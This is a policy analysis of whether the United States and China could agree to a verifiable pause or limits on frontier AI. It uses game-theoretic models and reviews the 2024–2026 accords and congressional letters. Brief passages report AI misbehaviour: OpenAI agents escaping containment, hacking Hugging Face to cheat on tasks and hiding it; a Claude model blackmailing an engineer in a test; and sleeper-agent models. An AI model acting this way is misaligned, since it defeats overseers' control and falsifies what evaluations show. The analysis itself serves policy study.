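### The race as a two-player game

The administration's reasoning is easier to examine as a two-player game in which each country must choose whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. In the table below, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative and based on the assumption that each country would most like to race alone, would next prefer that both pause, and would least like to pause alone.

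| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Bessent's remark of 8 September covers only the right-hand column. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing, so it should race. Trump's remark adds the left-hand column, where China pauses and the United States still does better by racing, getting 4 instead of 3. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2 each, although both would be better off if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that NSCAI described in its discussion of nuclear command.

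A promise alone would not change the result, because each side would still gain by breaking it. Checks could. Suppose the two countries agree to pause, and each has a probability *d* of detecting a violation before the cheater gains a decisive lead. If one side catches the other, it goes back to racing and both get 2. If it misses the violation, the cheater gets 4 and the honest side gets 1. On average, a cheater can then expect:

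2*d* + 4(1 − *d*) = 4 − 2*d*

Each country gets 3 if both keep the agreement, so cheating stops being worthwhile once *d* is greater than one half. Inspectors only have to catch enough violations, early enough, that a government expects to lose by cheating.

Checks also protect the honest side when the other government cheats anyway. With detection probability *d*, the honest side can expect 1 + *d*. If the United States thinks that China will cheat with probability *c*, the agreement is worth this much to it:

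3(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 + *d*)

Whenever *c* is less than 1/(2 − *d*), that is more than the 2 it would get from an open race. The next table shows how much difference detection makes.

| Chance of catching a violation in time | Expected value of cheating | Expected value of complying while the other side cheats | An agreement beats racing if the chance that China cheats is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
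| 50% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 91% |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100% |

Without checks, the United States should agree to pause only if it thinks China is more likely than not to comply. With a 90% chance of catching a violation in time, it could agree even if it thought China was 90% likely to cheat. So "the Chinese won't pause" is a strong objection to a pause without checks but a much weaker one to a pause with good checks, provided China would sign.

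These results depend on how much each side thinks it could gain by winning. If whoever wins AI wins everything, as Trump suggested, racing alone is worth far more than 4. If it is worth 20, cheating remains attractive until the chance of detection passes about 94%. Vance's fear of enslavement and Bessent's view that nothing else would matter imply that pausing alone is far worse than 1, which also makes an agreement harder to justify. If pausing alone is worth −20, a 90% chance of detection justifies an agreement only when the United States puts the chance of Chinese cheating below about 31%. An official who believes the stakes are this high can reasonably demand nearly perfect verification, though none of these three has given this as his reason for opposing a pause.

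The danger that worried Amodei, by contrast, makes racing less attractive. Suppose that any race carries some risk that people lose control of AI, and that both countries would value that disaster at −10. In the original game, racing alone is then worse than pausing together once the risk exceeds about 7%. At a risk of 10%, racing alone is worth 2.6, while pausing together is still worth 3. Neither country would then want to cheat if it was confident that the other was complying. Each might still race out of fear, since pausing alone remains the worst outcome. At this 10% risk, the United States should pause if it is at least about 70% sure that China will do the same.

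Verification is easier in this second version of the game, because it only needs to reassure two governments that would both prefer to stop, rather than deter a government that wants to cheat. Much of the disagreement between Trump and Amodei is therefore about the size of the risk, which better inspections would not settle. If the risk is close to zero, as Trump implied when he called it a hoax, the first version applies.

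Real checks could also produce false alarms and late detections, which this simple model leaves out. A false alarm would restart the race when nobody had cheated. If that happened 20% of the time in the original game, the chance of catching real violations would have to rise from 50% to 60% for honesty to be the better choice. A violation that the United States discovers after a year may count as undetected if China needed only six months to pull ahead.

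Monitoring could even do harm if each side learned from it how close the race was but no limits followed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race between AI developers in which each team could move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. They found that the danger rose as the teams learned more about one another's abilities, since a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to skip precautions. Their result concerns a race without an agreement, so it is not an argument against verifying a pause. It does suggest that a government would be unwise to treat better intelligence about the other side as a safety measure in itself.

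The model also treats each country as a single player. In the United States, several companies compete with one another as well as with China, and Sacks advised them to solve their own version of the game without help. A US–China agreement would work only if each government could restrain its own companies. The US government showed some ability to do this in June 2026, when, as Garekar described, it used export controls to keep two of Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for a couple of weeks.

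### The US–China commission

The US–China commission endorsed racing before Trump returned to office. It published its annual report to Congress on 19 November 2024, three days after Biden and Xi issued their statement in Lima about nuclear weapons. Its leading recommendation was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every kind of mental work.

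The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to fund those contracts. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the US defense procurement system. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others. The recommendation was about how to win the race and did not mention a pause, an agreement with China or verification.

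Commissioner Jacob Helberg defended the idea to Reuters when the report came out. He said that China was racing toward AGI, and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Like Bessent, he described what China was doing but didn't address whether an agreement might change it. Helberg later joined the Trump administration as under secretary of state for economic affairs.

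Whether China was racing toward AGI in 2024 is disputed. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that Chinese leaders take AI very seriously but are "not AGI-pilled". He thought they mainly wanted to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government services, while the leading American companies concentrated on AGI. He added that some founders of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI, but for most it is not the main goal.

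If Chan is right, the two countries value the outcomes differently, and the game above overstates what China would lose from a limit on the largest training runs. China might give up a race to AGI more easily than it would give up using AI in its factories. But Chan was describing priorities in mid-2026, and they could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe the United States was about to build something decisive. A crash program of the kind the commission recommended might convince them.

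The history of the original Manhattan Project makes the comparison awkward. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Reliable information about Germany's progress had come late, and the project continued even though one of the main reasons for it was gone.

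Eric Schmidt, who had chaired NSCAI, criticized the idea of an AI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he published with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang in March 2025. They argued that China would respond if the United States tried to build a system that could dominate it. A huge project would be hard to hide, and China might sabotage it or attack its data centers. That visibility could also help inspectors, since a program large enough to provoke sabotage is probably large enough for satellites to find. The paper proposed deterrence, however, and did not rely on a verified treaty.

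In its 2025 report, the commission again called for national efforts to stay ahead. It asked Congress to adopt a goal of leading in quantum computing by 2030. It also proposed combining several offices that handle export controls and sanctions into one body, because of what it called China's systematic and persistent evasion of those rules.

Chip smuggling by Chinese companies is weak evidence that the Chinese government would break an agreement it had signed, because the export controls they evade are American laws that China never promised to obey. The smuggling is better evidence about whether violations can be detected. The commission could describe a pattern of evasion only because US agencies, journalists and researchers had discovered many cases, though nobody knows how many they missed.

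Congress did not have to follow the commission's advice on AGI. The administration came closest to following it in November 2025, when Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The program uses government data and supercomputers to apply AI to scientific research, but it does not try to build AGI ahead of China. Private companies have continued to pay for most of the race, and Chan expected American firms to spend a trillion dollars or more on data centers and computing in 2027.

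### Whether racing keeps China away or brings it to talks

Critics of the administration reply that its prediction may be self-fulfilling. Chinese leaders can listen to Bessent, Trump and Vance and conclude that the Americans won't pause. In the game above, a China that expects the United States to race should race as well. Each government could then point to the other's behavior as proof that it was right, even if both would have preferred to stop.

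R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House and had since left government, doubted in the same Brookings podcast that competition drives most US policy. He called the American talk of a race "a rationalization of policy" that officials add after the fact. In his view, the idea has deeper political and economic roots in China, though both governments use it to advance other goals. The podcast's host, Ryan Hass, noted that the administration often invokes the race to justify more energy production and less regulation of AI companies. If Edelman is right, evidence that China would pause might change American policy very little, because officials would still have their other reasons for it.

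The Center for American Progress argued that a slowdown requires self-interest on both sides, not trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system out of control could threaten that. Xi had also said publicly that AI must always remain under human control. The think tank suggested that Beijing may worry most about an American company releasing a dangerous model too early under pressure from competitors and investors. That worry gives China a reason to want the United States to slow down, but less reason to slow down itself, particularly if the party thinks its own laboratories are under control, as the think tank believes it does.

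The administration disputes the charge that racing drives China away. On 14 May 2026, during the Beijing summit, Bessent told CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because of that lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He doubted that the two countries would be having the same conversation if China were that far ahead. He repeated the point before the New York talks in September, when he said that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and was open to discussing shared risks. McGuire, the former Biden official, had made a similar case for negotiating from a position of strength.

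Events in 2026 are consistent with this answer. The United States was ahead and did not slow down, and China still agreed to a Super Intelligence Dialogue. But China had also agreed to talks with the Biden administration in 2023, so its interest in dialogue did not begin with Trump's policy. Both administrations negotiated while the United States was ahead, so it is hard to tell how China would have behaved without that lead.

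Bessent has also explained China's interest differently. In the October interview that Brown reported, he said that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". He said that an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic helped convince them that the technology was very powerful. He described some Chinese models as 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones, but without guardrails and available anywhere in the world. On this account, Beijing came to the talks partly because its own technology had alarmed it. That would have happened whether China was first or second in AI, which suggests that a shared danger can bring China to negotiate without American dominance.

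The lead might still help the United States get better terms. A country that is behind has more to gain from an agreement that stops the leader, and more to fear from a race it expects to lose. But an equal pause would preserve the American advantage, so Chinese commentators could call it containment. A larger lead should make a pause more attractive to the United States, but it also makes the pause look more like permanent second place to China. China might accept that in return for something else, such as looser export controls, but the administration would then have to give up part of the advantage it says makes talks possible.

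Nobody knows how large the US lead is. Edelman said it might be three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asked. With a three-month lead, the United States could not safely pause alone for long and would need to discover Chinese cheating within weeks. An eighteen-month lead would allow it to take more risks and give inspectors longer to work. Vance and Bessent both treat the lead as something to protect, but the United States could also use that time to try an agreement and see whether China keeps it.

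So far the lead has coincided with talks and an incident channel, neither of which requires China to slow down. The administration has not asked China to accept limits, so whether the lead could persuade it to do so is untested. In the 10 November speech where he described the next round of talks, Bessent said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and would have to reconcile competition with responsibility. The Straits Times reported no proposal in the speech for either country to slow down.

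## Accords that officials accepted without verification

The Biden and Trump administrations both made AI accords with China that neither side can verify. Officials defended the accords by saying the two countries faced the same dangers, or that regular contact would make misunderstandings less likely. They did not claim in public that the United States could tell if China violated them.

The public record of what the two sides agreed is also thin, and some of it comes from only one government.

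| Date and place | What was agreed | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | To exchange views on AI risks | National Security Council statement | Separate statement that also protested US restrictions |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House account of the meeting | Account making the same point |
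| 14–15 May 2026, Beijing | A protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting powerful models | Bessent's television interview | Announcement of an AI dialogue |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel | White House fact sheet | Nearly identical State Council text |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans take part in major military actions | Bessent's television interview | Xi's general call for human control of AI |

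Each government can quote the other's published statements on the Lima and Washington accords. The evidence for the Beijing protocol and the Shenzhen pledge is mostly what Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC, and it is hard to accuse a government of breaking a promise it has not publicly acknowledged.

### Geneva and Lima

Before the Geneva talks, Biden officials told reporters that they did not expect specific results and would not negotiate over American policies to protect technology. Afterwards Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council's spokesperson, called the discussion "candid and constructive" but did not mention verification. She said that the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and that open lines of communication were part of managing competition responsibly.

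Distrust was no obstacle in Geneva because the two governments promised only to talk. Either could break that promise only by no longer attending, which the other would notice immediately. In their public statements, the two sides did not explain which risks they both recognized or whether either would change its own practices. In August 2024 the governments discussed holding a second round at a suitable time, but they never held it.

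The Lima statement contained a promise of the kind American officials had been asking for. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said that the United States, Britain and France had committed to full human control over nuclear weapons. He invited China and Russia to make similar statements but did not propose inspections.

The United States had already adopted this rule for itself. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon said it would keep a person "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden therefore gave up nothing in Lima, even if China ignored the statement. He also had little chance of getting more, because China had suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Neither country would have let the other examine its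 nuclear command system, which is among a nuclear power's most closely guarded secrets.

The clearest breach would be a machine that could order a nuclear launch without anyone's approval. The statement did not cover AI that detects an attack, selects targets or recommends a response. A leader who had a few minutes to decide and only an AI's assessment to go on would still count as in control under the text.

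Outsiders would struggle to notice even a clear breach of the Lima statement. In 1985 the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation if a nuclear strike killed the country's leaders. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed, a small crew in a bunker could launch the remaining missiles. The American public learned how it worked only in 1993, when the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair described it. Because the crew made the final decision, Perimeter might not have violated the statement. To find a fully automatic version, the United States would probably need a defector, an intercepted message or access to the software.

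### The Beijing protocol

In May 2026 officials were worried that criminals and terrorists would misuse AI. Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to fix them. Lawder reported that the American and Chinese delegations at the Beijing summit planned a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent told CNBC that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world", which suggests that China would not help write the rules.

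If such a protocol barred developers from releasing a highly capable model for anyone to download, a breach would be obvious because the release would be public. Poor security or careless screening of customers would be much harder to detect. American investigators might not learn that a criminal group had used a Chinese model until after an attack, and even then they might not know whether the developer had been negligent.

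Nothing public shows that the protocol covered downloadable models. China has promoted them abroad as a way to share AI with developing countries. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of a new Chinese-led AI organization, warned against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China therefore has strong reasons to reject a rule covering downloadable models, even though that rule would be the easiest to check.

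The two governments did not publish a protocol when the summit ended. Shedd, a former US intelligence official, told the risk analysis company Kharon that there had been no joint statement, and added, "That tells me a lot." He was commenting on the whole summit rather than on AI. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for a meeting on the risks of frontier models before Xi's visit to Washington. The AI terms the governments published after that visit did not mention the protocol. The protocol may have become part of the new dialogue, or the two sides may have dropped it.

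### The dialogue and the incident channel

Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security when he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York in September. He told reporters on 20 September that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that he also said it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". His call for transparency was close to an argument for verification, though each government would still choose what to reveal.

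Trump showed less interest in new rules. On 24 September, before he met Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. The day before, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested to the Security Council that governments start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Trump and Xi agreed on a two-country version of the alert system without the earlier steps. This was compatible with Trump's position because a channel for warnings doesn't restrict what anyone builds.

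In its fact sheet of 25 September, the White House announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for "SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also quotes China's text, which is almost the same but uses the term AI throughout. Yet Berkowitz reported that the White House had said both sides agreed to use the term Super Intelligence. Neither text defines "incident", and a disagreement about that word would be harmful, unlike the one about the name.

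Bessent was slightly clearer in his speech of 10 November, when he said that either nation should be able to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). It is still unclear which government should have called the other when the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, because the model and the victims were Chinese but the data arrived in the United States. Washington would have had good reason to call Beijing if the American models that hacked outside organizations in the summer had broken into a Chinese bank. If they attacked only American targets, it might have seen no reason to call, although China would have liked to know what the models could do.

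A government would break the agreement by staying silent about a serious incident it knew about. To prove this, the other side would have to show that the incident happened, that it was serious enough to report and that the government knew. Victims and security companies can often show that an incident happened. Whether it was serious enough to report depends on a threshold that neither government has published, and proving that the government knew would probably require spying on it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements also did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

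A communication channel is useful only if both governments use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. The September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The published AI terms do not require either side to answer the other's calls.

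In the same November speech, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times reported. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing models and practices for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. These were his expectations, so China would not break a promise if the exchanges never took place. He did not say whether developers in either country would have to adopt the practices.

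The easiest promise to check was the date of the next meeting, which both governments had set for November. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had counted the New York talks as the first AI dialogue and placed them within the existing trade consultations. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were still establishing the dialogue. He expected the Shenzhen summit to advance it.

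News coverage through early December does not report a separate session. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the next round. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen. The official Chinese account of the meeting does not mention one, so this report deserves little weight without a published text.

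### Human involvement in military action

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described a broader promise than the one Biden had obtained. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence, he said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

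These are two different rules. If a human must take part in every military decision that an AI makes, both countries may already be breaking the agreement. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without a person's approval, though nobody has defined whether its software counts as SI, either. If the rule covers only major operations, it would allow Phalanx, as well as a drone that picks its own targets after a general has ordered an attack. Bessent seemed to prefer the narrower rule later in the interview, when he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

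The word "involved" is also vague. It could mean that a person approves each strike, that a person watches and can intervene, or only that someone turned the system on. The Pentagon's directive lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons, so requiring a person to approve each strike would require a change in American policy, which Bessent did not announce.

Other countries cannot tell from seeing a missile hit a ship whether a person chose the target. Intelligence agencies might learn something from training manuals, exercises or intercepted communications. The tamper-resistant records that the NSCAI proposed in 2021 would provide better evidence, if both sides agreed to keep them and show them to inspectors. Bessent did not describe any such records.

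The Chinese record only partly supports Bessent's description of the pledge. According to Xinhua's report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should improve their coordination on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. This statement does not mention weapons or military operations, so American officials could not use it to show that China had broken a specific military promise. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

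The administration evidently saw no conflict between the pledge and competing with China on AI. Bessent called the pledge very important and said it had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the summit.

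That is plausible if the pledge covers only the decision to begin a major operation, since few commanders would want a machine to start a war. It is less plausible if the pledge also covers decisions during a battle. Armed forces want AI partly because it reacts faster than people, so requiring it to wait for a person would greatly affect the competition.

### Why an unchecked promise can still be useful

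The best argument for these accords is that a government has little reason to break a rule it would follow anyway. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains from a computer error that starts a nuclear war, or from terrorists who use its own models to attack it. An official can distrust China in general and still expect it to keep its word on such subjects.

The incident channel also gives a government a selfish reason to be honest. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese power stations, China might think the US government had ordered the attack and retaliate. A quick warning would help China defend itself and would also protect the United States from retaliation. This incentive is strong when an accident crosses the border and looks like an attack. A government has little incentive to report an accident that stays inside its own country and would only embarrass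 it, so the channel will probably miss many of those.

Regular talks may have some value even when a particular meeting achieves little. Analysts told CBS News in September that the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating. Sarah Beran, a former diplomat who now leads the National Committee on US–China Relations, said in November that she had never stopped believing in communication as a way to manage differences, though she was talking about the whole relationship rather than AI. The AI talks have not been regular so far, since the Geneva dialogue ended after one round and its successor had to start again two years later.

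A simple calculation shows when an unchecked promise is worth making. Let *p* be the probability that China keeps the promise and *b* the benefit to the United States if it does. Let *k* be what it costs the United States to keep its own side, and *h* the harm it suffers if it relies on the promise and China cheats. The promise is worth making if:

*pb* − *k* − (1 − *p*)*h* > 0

which is the same as:

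*p* > (*k* + *h*) / (*b* + *h*)

Suppose the benefit is 10 and the cost is 1. If the United States takes no extra risks because of the promise, *h* is zero, and the promise is worthwhile if China has more than a 10% chance of keeping it. If the United States relies on the promise so heavily that cheating would cause a harm of 30, that chance must be above about 78%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that an unchecked promise becomes dangerous when a government lowers its guard because of it.

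The United States gave up almost nothing in Lima, because the rule was already American policy. The promise was worth making even if China would probably ignore it, as long as the United States kept watching Chinese nuclear forces as before. A pause would require giving up much more, and a country that stopped while its rival continued could suffer great harm. Bessent can therefore say that the Chinese won't pause and still accept their word about human involvement in military action.

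The case for these accords is weaker than it looks if the benefit *b* counts only what the promise adds, as it should. If China would have kept humans in charge of its nuclear weapons anyway, the Lima statement did not make those weapons safer. It may have reassured American officials, but a promise nobody can check should not reassure them much. It might help Chinese officials who oppose automation win an argument within their government, though there is no public evidence that it has.

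### Whether the promise binds only one side

The R Street Institute objects that an agreement nobody can check holds back the side that honors it. Such an agreement could limit American commanders more than Chinese ones, even if US leaders are no more honest than China's, because more people can expose an American violation. Congress can question generals, officials can leak documents and journalists can publish them. Chinese officers answer to the Communist Party, which controls the press.

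How much this matters depends on what the sentence forbids. It mattered little in Lima, where the United States had already accepted the limit. It could matter a lot if the Shenzhen pledge applied to every decision by a military AI. In a war over Taiwan, for example, both sides would try to jam each other's communications. American drones that needed a person's approval might stop attacking when they lost contact, while Chinese drones that didn't need approval kept attacking. The narrower version of the pledge would avoid this problem but would allow most of the autonomous weapons that worry people.

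The incident channel could favor the less honest side in another way. A useful warning might reveal what an unreleased model can do or which safeguards failed. If the United States reported its accidents and China reported none, China would learn more than the United States did. American officials could reduce this risk by describing the danger without the technical details. They could also share less if China shared nothing, which gives both governments some reason to cooperate.

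Over time, the channel would also produce evidence about China's honesty. If American companies traced ten serious attacks to runaway Chinese models over several years, and China had not warned the United States about any of them, officials would know the channel wasn't working. The Lima statement offers no such test, because a government could break it for decades without anyone outside finding out.

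Even if both governments are honest, these accords may achieve little unless capable agencies carry them out. Asia Society argues that without such agencies, support from the two presidents "produces a channel rather than a process."

The Brookings paper that called the Geneva talks a mismatch favors technical exchange over a deal modeled on arms control. An arms control treaty is valuable mainly if the other side obeys it, but a technical method can be useful regardless. If Chinese researchers described a test that reveals when a model is hiding its abilities, American engineers could try it on their own models without needing to know whether Chinese companies used it. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a Brookings discussion in October on how to make the new dialogue practical.

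Technical exchange is also risky. A good test for dangerous abilities may reveal how to produce them, and RAND has warned that exchanges could help Chinese developers catch up. Officials could begin with methods that do little to make a model more capable, such as ways to record accidents or rate their severity. This would also give the incident channel the definitions it lacks. Sharing these methods would not stop a government from building a more powerful model in secret. To prevent that, the United States would need a limit it could check.

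## The view that limits are worth seeking if they can be checked

Most officials who have asked for an AI limit that the United States could check are Democrats in Congress. On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on how both countries develop, test and use frontier models. They also wanted the two governments to work out, as part of the negotiations, how each could tell whether the other was complying. McGuire and Banks, by contrast, see the difficulty of verification as a reason not to seek such an agreement.

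### The senators' letter

Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led the letter. His 16 co-signers included Maria Cantwell of Washington, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, Tammy Duckworth of Illinois and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* contains long extracts. The senators wanted the talks to focus on:

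- standards for developing and testing models
- oversight and monitoring of models
- human control over autonomous systems
- "technological verification of any agreed upon terms"

The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They presented it as part of an effort to keep people from using AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harm. A pause would only partly serve that purpose, because criminals could still misuse existing models. IANS doesn't report how long the pause would last or which models it would cover, and negotiators would need to settle both before anyone could design the checks.

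It is unclear whether the senators would refuse an agreement without verification. They asked for talks with a "specific focus" on verification, which puts it on the agenda but does not make it a condition. IANS read the letter more strongly, describing enforcement as central to any deal.

This matters most for military AI, where the senators wanted people to keep meaningful control over the autonomous and unmanned systems that both countries are adding to their armed forces. But NSCAI had concluded in 2021 that nobody could verify a ban on autonomous weapons, and the pledge Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit has no checks. If the senators insist on verifying "any" agreed terms, they should reject such promises; otherwise, they need to decide which ones they would accept without checks.

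"Technological" is vague too. It could refer to hardware that reports what chips are doing, software that records how a developer trained a model, or just satellites. It seems to leave out human inspectors, who did much of the verification under the INF Treaty.

The senators thought existing safeguards in both countries were insufficient. In the United States, testing advanced models before release is voluntary. China reportedly requires developers to test and register some AI applications, but the senators were not sure how consistently it applies those rules. If they cannot tell how China applies its existing rules, they would struggle to judge a new Chinese promise without access to the test results. China would also have a problem, because Washington cannot promise that every American developer will take part in voluntary testing. The senators wanted Congress to keep working on domestic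 rules without waiting for a deal. Those rules would also give American negotiators something they could credibly offer.

Test results can mislead even if both governments are honest. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The agents also tried to hide their cheating. A developer could run every agreed test on a model that behaves this way, report the scores truthfully and still give the other country a false picture of what the model would do.

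The senators compared the task to nuclear negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union, which led to agreements with ways to verify compliance. Those agreements are good evidence that two countries can agree on checks without trusting each other, but they do not show that AI is as easy to check as missiles. The INF treaty was also signed six years after talks began, but the senators wrote that the United States "cannot delay" because AI is developing so quickly.

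Their request conflicted with what Trump had recently told the United Nations. According to Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's report on the letter, he had rejected a global body to govern AI and said he would not stifle a technology in which the United States was ahead. An agreement between two countries would avoid the first objection, but a pause would still hold back American companies.

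Seventeen senators are about a quarter of the 67 needed to approve a treaty if all 100 vote. They also could not force Trump to raise the subject. The summit that week produced only a dialogue and an incident channel.

### Letters from House Democrats

Five days before the senators wrote to Trump, 29 House Democrats sent a letter to Rubio and Bessent. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, led the letter with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), the signers wanted shared safety standards and "red lines", a permanent crisis channel, steps to keep advanced AI from spreading to third parties, and dialogue between American and Chinese researchers.

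The members complained that the two countries had "no reliable means to inform one another of or jointly address risks", which is a problem of communication rather than compliance. The crisis channel they wanted resembles the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on a week later. The red lines would go further by ruling some things out, but without a way to check compliance, they would only be stated commitments.

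Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who signed that letter, had also circulated a broader one urging the administration to lead a coordinated international effort to create a global framework for AI, Gold (2026) reported on 14 September in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*. A global framework might eventually cover countries that a deal with China would not. But Kratsios had already told the Security Council that the administration rejected global governance of AI, so her proposal probably had even less chance than the senators'.

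### Mark Beall's testimony

More than a year earlier, Congress had heard a proposal for a deal that depended on verification. On 25 June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". One witness was Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who was by then president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He did not speak for the Pentagon or the committee.

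Beall told the committee that the United States was in two AI races with China. One was for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage. He wanted the United States to win it by deregulating, giving its armed forces new AI within days instead of months, and supplying American technology to allies before they had to choose China's.

Beall said that the other race, toward superintelligence in the older sense of the word, "cannot be won – only survived". He compared it to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the superpowers stepped back from nuclear war. He thought that the United States might need a treaty and should be open to "a narrow bilateral dialogue with China on superintelligence". With "appropriate verification measures", he said, "maybe there could be a deal."

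This condition is clearer than the one in the senators' letter, since Beall considered a deal possible only if verification worked. But he did not say in his opening statement which measures would be appropriate, how close to superintelligence either country could go, or what the United States should do if China broke the deal.

Beall's proposal might be easier for American officials to accept than a general pause, but it would be harder to check. Inspectors could check a cap on all large training runs by counting chips and data centers. But Beall wanted the United States to keep building AI quickly for commercial and military uses, so inspectors would also have to confirm that neither country was using the same equipment to pursue superintelligence.

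Eight members of each party attended the hearing, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Some members of both parties took the danger seriously. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an Anthropic test in which the company's Claude model tried to blackmail an engineer, and about research on "sleeper agents", models that could behave normally for months before they activate. The blogger thezvi collected these exchanges in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

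Another Republican, Dusty Johnson of South Dakota, asked about the trade-off between safety and speed, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Beall answered that the United States lacked nuclear energy largely because it had overregulated the industry. He thought "smart guardrails" on AI could prevent a similar overreaction later.

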